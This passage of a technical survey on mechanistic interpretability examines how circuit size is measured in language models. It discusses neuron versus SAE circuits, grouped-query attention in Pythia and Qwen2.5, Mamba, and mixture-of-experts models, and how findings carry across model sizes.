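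$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If a model's average logit difference is 4 when intact, 0 when fully ablated and 3.6 when only the circuit is left, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

Both tests are necessary because a model can have two sets of neurons that each produce the same behaviour. Either set would pass the first test on its own. But if one set were removed, the other would still produce the behaviour, so the removed set's completeness would be far from 0.

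### About 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Many researchers believed that neurons were a poor unit for circuits and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are usually easier to describe than neurons. But researchers have to train the SAE, and its reconstruction is never perfect.

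Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence that test whether the verb agrees with its subject. Some types put a phrase or a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The team computed attribution scores from 300 pairs of sentences per type and tested the circuits on 40 others. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The SAE circuits were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

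The results differ from earlier work because of the units compared and the attribution method. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which mix the neurons' contributions together, rather than the neurons themselves. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favours features that line up with individual neurons. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

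Many of the neurons in the circuit have plausible roles. At the subject noun, the circuit includes middle-layer neurons that respond to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, it includes neurons in the final layers that respond to cues for singular or plural verb forms.

Even so, the 100 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The circuit contains only MLP neurons, while the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb keep running throughout the test. Mean ablation is also much less demanding than the optimiser-driven test that Braun and colleagues used on their small model, so a circuit that had to pass their test would probably be larger.

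The same pattern held in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two models from the same Google family that differ roughly fourfold in size. However, Arora and colleagues were testing neurons against SAE features and drew no conclusion about whether the larger model needs more neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

A second task requires two steps of recall. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the model's five most likely next tokens, except for 12 neurons that were active on every task.

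On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested each group by multiplying its activity by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons represent the intermediate step. Scaling any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the top answer. In most of the 50 questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

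These interventions are good evidence that some individual neurons matter in an 8-billion-parameter model. The count of 257 is less informative, because it includes every neuron above a cutoff rather than only those needed for the answer. The 23 neurons that the researchers could interpret were also picked by hand, and they make up about a tenth of the 257.

### Whether every example uses the same neurons

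The sentences in the agreement test come from templates and closely resemble one another. A single circuit may not describe any of the examples well when they are more varied. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including two-digit addition, indirect object identification, copying an object's colour from a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They used five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 examples of each task.

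For each example, the study took the top 10% of units by attribution score. The units were either individual neurons or whole components (attention heads and entire MLP blocks). The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, a median of 88.6% of an example's selected components belonged to the task's circuit, compared with only 3.9% of its selected neurons.

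Li and Subramani then set each circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on its own task and on the other five. Their measure of necessity corrects for the general damage of removing anything at all, by comparing the circuit with a random set of the same size and composition:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random set}-\text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

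The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed. A gap near zero means the circuit matters no more to its own task than the other circuits do on average.

| Model | Parameters | Neurons | Necessity, components | Specificity gap, components | Necessity, neurons | Specificity gap, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
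| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B | 239,616 | 0.47 | 0.4 points | 0.57 | 26.0 points |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 2.6B | 239,616 | 0.63 | 1.1 points | 0.41 | 31.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 229,376 | 0.49 | −0.6 points | 0.51 | 19.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 3.2B | 229,376 | 0.51 | 0.2 points | 0.42 | 26.4 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.0B | 350,208 | 0.69 | 2.7 points | 0.53 | 43.5 points |

These figures are averages over the six tasks. In every model, circuits of components were important, but about equally so for all the tasks, while disabling a circuit of neurons hurt its own task most. Setting activity to its average instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

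There is no clear trend with size. Qwen3 4B has the largest gap for neurons, but both Llama models have smaller gaps than the corresponding Gemma models, which have fewer parameters. The instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models also differ from their base versions by 5 to 7 points, despite being the same size. The experiment covers only three families and a narrow range of sizes, none below a billion parameters, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of design. Li and Subramani suggest that a much larger model could have circuits that are both stable across examples and specific to one task.

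Looking only for features shared across examples can miss the ones a model uses to do the task. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, using SAE features, and found 256 features that at least half of the examples shared. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

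The choice of attribution method also affects which neurons and components are included in a circuit. Circuits found for the same task with integrated gradients and with RelP shared, on average, only 16% of their combined neurons. They shared 23% of their combined components, less than the 56% shared by circuits for two different tasks when both were found with integrated gradients. A difference between a small and a large model is therefore hard to interpret if researchers used a different method for each.

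Training length may be another confounder. Li and Subramani tracked component circuits as OLMo-2-1B trained, this time counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Within the first 32 billion tokens, these components made up 44% to 67% of an example's circuit, depending on the task. Between about 400 billion and 4 trillion tokens, they never made up more than 26%. The early stage has close to the same number of tokens per parameter as Pythia-12B had at the end of training, and the late stage is between the final values for Pythia-160M and Pythia-70M. If Pythia behaves similarly, its smaller models could have less consistent circuits just because they trained for longer relative to their size.

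### Counts, percentages and cutoffs

Researchers have used three rules to decide how large a circuit is, and each can create an apparent effect of model size. The simplest is a fixed count, such as 100 neurons, which is a much smaller percentage of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-160M.

A fixed percentage has the opposite problem. The top 10% of neurons would be 3,686 in Pythia-160M and 52,429 in Pythia-6.9B, whatever the behaviour needed. This also limits what the sizes of Li and Subramani's task circuits can show. At the neuron level, ARC Challenge circuits had between 160 and 276 neurons, depending on the model, while circuits for copying colours had between 4,695 and 6,874. Every example started with the same percentage, so the sizes mainly measure how far the examples of a task agree, and copying colours does not necessarily need more neurons.

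The ARC Challenge circuit in Gemma 2 2B has only about 173 neurons, or 0.07% of the total. Removing them cut the model's accuracy by more than half, from 57% to roughly what it would get by guessing among four answers.

The third rule keeps every neuron that contributes more than a fixed share of the output, as in the Dallas experiment. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons in a small model, each contributing 1%, and on 1,400 neurons in a larger one, each contributing 0.07%. A cutoff of 0.5% would keep all 100 neurons in the small model and none of the 1,400 in the larger one.

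The choice of unit can affect the count as much as the rule does. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two units. In their 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions. A circuit of 200 units is 0.04% of Llama's neurons, but only 0.007% of its neuron-position pairs on a six-token prompt. A longer prompt would make the second percentage even smaller for the same model. Li and Subramani sum each neuron's score over all positions, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of Arora and colleagues.

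The same problem affects the comparison between neurons and SAE features. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits averaged 226 features and neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons, though the two kinds were about equally necessary and specific. This tenfold difference does not show that features are the sparser unit, so it does not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who found the two equally sparse. The 10% was a share of all 239,616 neurons, but for features it was a share of only those whose activity differed between the original and counterfactual prompts, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. The feature circuits therefore started out roughly 8 to 22 times smaller. Li and Subramani also did not shrink either kind of circuit until it failed a common test.

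Defining a circuit as a percentage of a model's components can affect how much the circuits of different tasks seem to overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and nearly all of those ranked highest by integrated gradients were MLP blocks. Two tasks that each use almost every MLP block are bound to overlap. In the Gemma models, components shared by two tasks made up 83% to 88% of their combined circuits, compared with 45% to 49% in the Llama and Qwen models, which have more attention heads. This gap is due to the models' design rather than their parameter count.

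A better rule is to hold the quality of the circuit constant across models. One could find the smallest number of neurons that reaches, say, 0.9 faithfulness and 0.1 completeness in each model, then report it alongside the model's total number of neurons. Even this comparison would be fair only if all the models could do the task and the attribution method worked equally well in each.

### Older measurements across whole families

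None of the circuit experiments described here applies one attribution method and one stopping rule to every size in a model family. The Gemma 2 comparison comes closest, with two sizes. Some older studies cover far more sizes, but they measure how active, easily described or informative neurons are, not how much a behaviour depends on them.

Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons were active in OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. More than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never became active over more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the other neurons were active less often in the larger models. The 350-million-parameter model did not follow the general pattern, so a comparison that used it as the only small model could have been misleading.

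Dead neurons further complicate calculating the share of neurons a behaviour depends on. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, 100 neurons make up more than three times as large a share of the live neurons as of all neurons. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some apparently dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the test text. If larger models dedicate more neurons to rare patterns, as the work on shared neurons suggests, they will look more inactive than they are when tested on the same text as smaller models.

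Larger OPT models also had more neurons that detect particular words. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if it was active at least 95% of the time that any of a small group of tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, most of which detected variants of a single word, such as "school" and "Schools". Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle a limited number of simple patterns like these, so a larger model can give more of them their own neurons. This fits the finding that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, but a word detector may have little influence on any given behaviour.

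Another approach tests how easily neurons can be described in words. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and scored it by how well a model could simulate the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations and when the researchers changed the activation function of the model being studied. The project also included experiments on that model's size. However, these scores do not measure how many neurons a behaviour needs, and a neuron with a precise but obscure role could score badly because the explanation missed it.

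Sparse probing is the older measurement that comes closest to counting neurons. Gurnee trained simple classifiers to detect a feature of the text, such as whether it is Python code, from the activity of at most $k$ neurons in one layer of a Pythia model. If a classifier with $k=1$ does nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron has most of the information. Early layers often used combinations of neurons. For instance, they recognised "social security" using several neurons that each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Middle layers more often had a neuron that seemed dedicated to one broad property, such as the programming language.

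Probing finds neurons that contain information, whether or not the model uses it. Larger models also give the classifier more neurons to choose from (16,384 per layer in Pythia-6.9B against 2,048 in Pythia-70M), so the best single neuron is likely to do better for that reason alone. Gurnee found that not all features followed the average trend towards sparsity. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others split into more specific features, each with its own neurons, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear trend. A single formula relating the number of neurons to model size would therefore be wrong for many features, even if it were right on average.

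## Attention design against parameter count in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Attention heads are easier to count than neurons, since even a model with 7 billion parameters has only about a thousand of them. But a head is not the same unit in every model. In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Venkatesh argues that the number of heads a behaviour depends on is determined mostly by the design of the attention layer and much less by parameter count. If so, a finding from Pythia-160M might fail to carry over to a larger model because of its design rather than its size. The two families in the study do differ sharply in how many heads a behaviour depends on, but much of the difference could come from how the experiment removes heads.

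### Shared keys and values

In multi-head attention, every head $i$ has its own queries $Q_i$, keys $K_i$ and values $V_i$. Grouped query attention (GQA) keeps $h$ query heads per layer but gives them only $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ sets of keys and values, known as key-value heads. Each key-value head serves $r = h/n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ query heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}$$

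The brackets mean rounding down, and the numbering starts at zero. With $r=6$, query heads 0 to 5 use key-value head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use key-value head 1. With $r=1$, this is multi-head attention. Query heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, but they use the same value vectors.

Developers use GQA to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing key-value heads makes that store $r$ times smaller. Venkatesh argues that sharing also creates a bottleneck, because damage to one key-value head affects every query head in its group.

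### Six models and three tasks

The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention (GQA), on three tasks.

For indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient, Venkatesh sampled 500 sentences per model. Each head was scored on 20 sentences by how much the logit difference between the two names fell when that head was removed. For induction, Venkatesh gave each model 200 random sequences in which a pair of tokens, A and B, appeared once and A appeared again at the end, then measured how well the model predicted B. For factual recall, each model completed 493 simple facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. One version used the facts each model completed correctly, and another used only those that all three models in a family completed correctly.

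Venkatesh reports two main metrics. The top head score is the damage from removing the most important head. Heads-to-80% is the number of heads that must be removed, in greedy order, before the model loses 80% of its performance on the task.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Name task | Induction | Shared facts | Each model's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
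| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The last four columns give heads-to-80%. At face value, these counts support Venkatesh. The Qwen2.5 counts stay between 1 and 6 over a 14-fold range of model sizes, and Qwen2.5-7B needs fewer removals on every task than Pythia-1.4B, which is a fifth of its size.

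Size does seem to change where the important heads are. The head that matters most for factual recall is in layer 4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in layer 0, the first layer, in the 1.5B and 7B models. On the name task, the top head moves from layer 23, the last layer, in the 0.5B model to layer 0 in the 1.5B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, which is a strong term for a difference between one small model and two larger ones.

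The paper is also inconsistent about factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B). Its table gives one head removal, but its text gives eight. The discrepancy matters because a fall from eight heads to one would be an effect of size within a single design, which would contradict the paper's title.

### What one removal takes away

Removing a head from Pythia disables only that head, while a single removal in Qwen2.5 seems to disable a group of six or seven. Venkatesh writes that removing a key-value head disables every query head that shares it, and the rankings fit this. The five top-scoring heads for the name task in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 of layer 0, which all share key-value head 1. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also share one key-value head.

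Counting query heads instead reverses the result on the name task. Pythia needs 5, 2 and 3 heads from smallest to largest model, while Qwen2.5 needs 7, 6 and 7. For induction, if each of the six removals from Qwen2.5-7B were in a different group, they could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. On each model's own facts, Pythia-6.9B needs four heads and Qwen2.5-7B needs seven. The shared facts are the only case where Pythia still needs far more heads at every size.

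The key-value head is arguably the natural unit, since changing its values affects every query head in its group. But a researcher can also silence a single query head by zeroing its output before it reaches the residual stream, and that would be the fair comparison with Pythia.

### General damage at layer 0

Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, so damaging layer 0 can impair a model's performance on almost any task. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two key-value heads per layer, so removing one from layer 0 disables half of that layer's attention.

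The results look like this kind of damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 ranks highest for both the name task and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for these tasks are heads 1 and 0 of layer 0, which share a key-value head. Tracking who gave a mango to whom has little in common with recalling the currency of Japan, so if both abilities fail when the same part of the model is damaged, that part is more likely to serve a general function than to be a circuit for either task. The induction results can't be used to check this, because the head ranking for that task used attention patterns rather than damage.

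Li and Subramani also found general-purpose parts in their circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads gave the start-of-text token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt, a pattern that is unlikely to be part of any particular task.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from the middle layers, which did not hurt performance on the task and sometimes improved it. This shows that removing an arbitrary head is not enough to break the task, but it does not show that layer 0 is specific to the task. A better control would measure how well the model predicts ordinary text after the layer 0 removal.

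Removing the top head from Qwen2.5-1.5B changed the logit difference on the name task from 1.368 to −1.030, so the model came to favour the wrong name. This suggests something more specific than a loss of preference, which would have left the difference near zero. However, the giver's name occurs twice in the sentence and the recipient's only once, so a damaged model that defaults to the most frequent name would make the same mistake.

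The size of the damage is also uncertain. The reported loss of factual accuracy is 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. According to the text, these losses came from removing one key-value head, but according to the table, they came from removing every head in layer 0.

Zeroing may also exaggerate the damage, because later layers never receive such an input in normal use. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats harm from zeroing only as evidence that a model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of what they do. In its pilot tests, which included a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, replacing heads with their average output often had nearly the same effect whichever set of heads was replaced. Repeating Venkatesh's experiment with average outputs would show how much of the concentration in Qwen2.5 depends on zeroing.

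### Different facts, prompts and training

The shared facts are common to the models within each family, but not to both families. Pythia's set has 84 facts and Qwen2.5's has 230. The prompts also differ, since Pythia completes a sentence and Qwen2.5 answers a question.

The choice of facts alone can change the count. Pythia-6.9B needs 4 removals on the 357 facts it knows and 93 on the 84 shared ones. Removing all the heads in layer 16 also eliminates its accuracy on the 357 facts. Venkatesh concludes that models with multi-head attention have no bottleneck comparable to Qwen2.5's, but this is true only of the shared facts.

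The figure of 135 for Pythia-160M is hard to interpret as a circuit size because the model has only 144 heads. Either attention contributes little to these answers, or the greedy order is a poor guide to which heads matter.

The name task has a different weakness: the models are not very good at it. Pythia-160M's average logit difference is 0.290, so the right name is typically only about 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one. When the preference is this small, a modest disturbance can count as 80% damage.

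Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training, and says that a proper test would train matched models with and without GQA. Such a test would be affordable at the size of Pythia-160M. Comparisons within one family, such as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, avoid most of these differences but cannot test the effect of attention design.

### Other models that share keys and values

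If GQA alone concentrated circuits, it should do so in every model family that uses it. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested six GQA models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?"

The researchers used activation patching. They swapped the two numbers to reverse the right answer, then copied a single query head's output from the "yes" prompt into the run on the "no" prompt. A score of 1 means the copy fully restores the "yes" answer, and 0 means it has no effect. Patching doesn't change what the two prompts have in common, so it is less likely than zeroing to pick out heads that do general processing.

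| Model | Top head's layer | Top score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads stood out, and the difference between "yes" and "no" prompts became visible in the residual stream only after their layer. In Llama and Gemma, the difference was visible before the top head's layer, so that head was strengthening an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the comparison over many components.

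Gemma is good evidence that GQA is not a sufficient cause, because none of its heads has much effect. Llama is less clear evidence, because its top head stands out from the second more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The claim that Llama's circuit is spread out therefore depends mostly on how early the signal appears. The degree of sharing does not explain the pattern either, since Qwen3-4B has the same number of query heads per key-value head as Llama 3 8B (four), and Qwen3-1.7B has the same number as Gemma 2 9B (two). Something else about the Qwen family, perhaps its training, may be responsible.

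In Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head for comparing numbers is in layer 18, far from the layer 0 heads that Venkatesh found. The tasks differ, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But one would expect this difference in layers if zeroing layer 0 breaks something that all prompts need.

Induction in Llama 3 8B seems to involve more than a few heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the model's heads, or roughly 30, in various layers, give at least 0.3 of their attention to the token an induction head should attend to. That is close to the 28 heads that had to be removed from Pythia-6.9B, although having the right attention pattern does not show that a head is necessary.

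Families that use GQA also differ in how similar their heads are. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up long-text processing by using a few heads to estimate which passages matter for the rest. One head could represent all 32 in a Llama model, while a Qwen model with seven query heads per key-value head needed about four.

The best support for a bottleneck effect comes from a more extreme design, multi-head latent attention, which computes the keys and values of all heads in a layer from one compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that all five induction heads detected in a model with 192 such heads were in layer 12. It suggests that heads are concentrated in one layer because they depend on the same compressed vector. This hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on five heads in one model, and the induction heads in a matched model with ordinary attention might also have been in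 one layer.

### Induction in Pythia-160M

Venkatesh concludes that Pythia-160M has no working induction circuit, because the model predicted the repeated token worse than chance and removing 20 heads made no meaningful difference. But the same paper's map of attention patterns shows a head in layer 8 that looks like a strong induction head. Its score of 0.672, the highest in the model, means that when a token appears a second time, the head puts about two-thirds of its attention on the expected position.

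Both results can be true because they measure different things. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its values and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore scores prefix matching (attending to the right token) separately from copying. The 0.672 score covers only prefix matching. The head could attend to the right position but add too little of B to the prediction, or other parts of the model could outweigh it.

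*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to training examples. A version of its method that used only the attention pattern was worse at finding the examples that promote induction than one that also used the values and output weights.

How researchers select heads can add to the disagreement. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) selects the top 2% of a model's heads by induction score. In Pythia-160M, that rule would select about three heads, whether or not they improved any prediction.

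Venkatesh's measured loss is also strange. The paper reports an advantage (the loss from random guessing minus the model's loss) of −7.668. Pythia-160M has 50,304 entries in its embedding table, so a uniform guess has a loss of $\ln 50{,}304$, or about 10.8. The model's loss must have been about 18.5, which corresponds to a probability of around one in 100 million for the right token. A model that merely lacked induction should do badly on random text, but a loss this high suggests that the model was very confident in wrong tokens. The random input may have disrupted the model in a way that had little to do with induction, or the measurement may have been faulty.

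The test is also hard, because only one pair of tokens repeats. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* used a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times, which gives a model much more evidence that the text is repetitive. A fairer test of Pythia-160M would use similar repetition, remove the layer 8 head, and check whether the probability of the correct token falls, even if that token is never the model's top prediction.

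Until someone does this, the "over 20" entry should not count as evidence about model size. Pythia-160M did no better than chance to begin with, so 80% damage was not a meaningful target, and the entry does not show that the model spreads induction over more than 20 heads.

### Mamba against a transformer

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison of designs, between Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Both models trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer, and Pythia has more parameters mostly because it has a second embedding table. Mamba has no attention heads. Instead, each layer keeps a state, a fixed-size summary of the text so far, and updates it at every token. A short convolution also mixes each token with the few before it.

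The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia and Mamba, with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most with it over a million tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did.

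The true gap may be somewhat wider. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search in Mamba had twice as many features to choose from. The best-matched features were also mostly simple, such as those that respond to a single token. More complex features tended to have lower correlations, so a high average could hide larger differences in them.

The choice of unit mattered much more than the 0.02. When Wang and colleagues matched each Pythia neuron with its nearest equivalent in Mamba, they found almost no similarity. Someone who looked only at neurons would conclude that the two models had little in common.

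The two designs also perform induction in a similar way. The researchers changed B in the earlier pair, then copied the resulting state into the original run one layer at a time. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the prediction of B, layer 20 had a smaller one, and most other layers had almost none. In Mamba, the convolution combines A and B, as a previous-token head does in a transformer. For unknown reasons, it writes the result into the state one token after B rather than at B.

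Induction in this Mamba model depends mainly on one layer, even though the model has no key-value heads to share. This does not show that Mamba's circuit is more concentrated than Pythia's, because a layer's entire state is a much larger unit than an attention head. The comparison also covers only one model size, so it cannot show whether the two designs become more or less alike as parameter count increases.

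### Mixture-of-experts models

Other design choices affect neurons rather than heads. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total and the number used per token. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters in total but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

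In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used sparse probing to compare experts with ordinary (dense) MLPs in 12 models. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of code, with classifiers that used 1 to 64 neurons. Single neurons identified the concepts better in experts than in dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has the same total size but uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts also tended to do better.

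If this holds, studying a dense sub-billion model would lead researchers to underestimate how readable the neurons of a large mixture-of-experts model are. But the probing method favoured the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They then took the best result across all experts and layers, which gave these models many more chances of a high score. The OLMo comparison also does not control for differences in training.

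Counting the experts a subject depends on can lead to a different conclusion than counting the neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they add to the residual stream, weighted by the router, and took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples on different subjects and about 6% for random sets.

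These neurons cluster in certain experts, but those experts also contain other neurons. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 1%, a tenth of the experts held 53% to 84% of the selected neurons. When they selected the top 12.5%, a tenth of the experts held 36% to 62%. Most experts that specialise in one subject also contain neurons for others, so removing a whole expert, like removing a key-value head, can disable more than the behaviour under study.

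Developers can also design models to be interpretable. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built MoE-X, which keeps most neurons in each expert inactive and routes tokens to the experts with the sparsest activity. It predicted text better than GPT-2, and they rated its units as more interpretable than the features of sparse autoencoders. MoE-X combines experts, enforced sparsity and a new router, so its results do not show how much using experts alone contributes.

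## The same mechanism in different sizes, random seeds and families

Two models can do a task in the same way with different numbers of heads, so the gap between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 head counts does not show that the families work differently. A finding from a small model may be that a certain kind of head exists, that it is in a certain layer, that it forms at a certain point in training, or that its effect has a certain strength. Some of these findings hold in larger models much better than others.

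### Five kinds of correspondence

Researchers often report a circuit as a list of locations, such as layer 4, head 6. Such a list is little help in finding the same circuit in another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the numbering of neurons.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding what should carry over from one model to another. He proposes five axes along which components in different models can correspond.

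| Axis | What the two components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have a head that continues repeated patterns |
| Positional | Their place in the network | Both heads are halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When they form | Both heads appear after about 2 billion training tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Both heads rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
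| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activity | Both heads occupy the same region of weight space |

A head's position can be described by its layer number (absolute) or by that number as a fraction of the model's total layers (relative). Heads in layer 6 of 12 and layer 16 of 32 have the same relative position but different absolute positions.

Trott considers function the only axis that two components must share to count as the same mechanism. Matches on the other axes add confidence: two heads that do the same job are more likely to work in the same way if they also form at the same time and depend on the same kind of partner. By his account, induction heads correspond on every axis except the configurational one, for which he cites no evidence. He thinks they generalise well partly because their job is defined in terms of tokens, which every language model has to process,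 rather than a human concept. Their success is therefore weak evidence that mechanisms for more abstract behaviours will generalise too.

One objection is that automated tools may soon find circuits in any model on demand, so nobody will need to generalise from one model to another. Trott rightly replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the circuits differ. But the objection is stronger for small models, because there would be much less reason to study them if finding circuits in large models were just as easy.

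The list leaves out magnitude, such as how strongly a head attends to the right token or how many heads take part. Trott also measured this and found that magnitude varies with model size.

### The same algorithm in larger Pythia models

The best evidence that a function carries over between sizes comes from indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at each of the 154 checkpoints. It also used three other tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For the 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameter models, it measured performance on the tasks but did not search for circuits.

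Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. They scored every connection with a form of integrated gradients, then looked for the smallest circuit in each model that kept at least 80% of that model's performance. When they tested a circuit, all the connections outside it carried activity from a prompt with a different answer.

At the end of training, Pythia-160M predicts the recipient's name in three steps. Induction heads detect that the giver's name has already occurred. Inhibition heads then use this information to redirect the name movers, as in GPT-2 small. In the last step, the name movers act alongside copy suppression heads, which lower the score of the name that appears most often.

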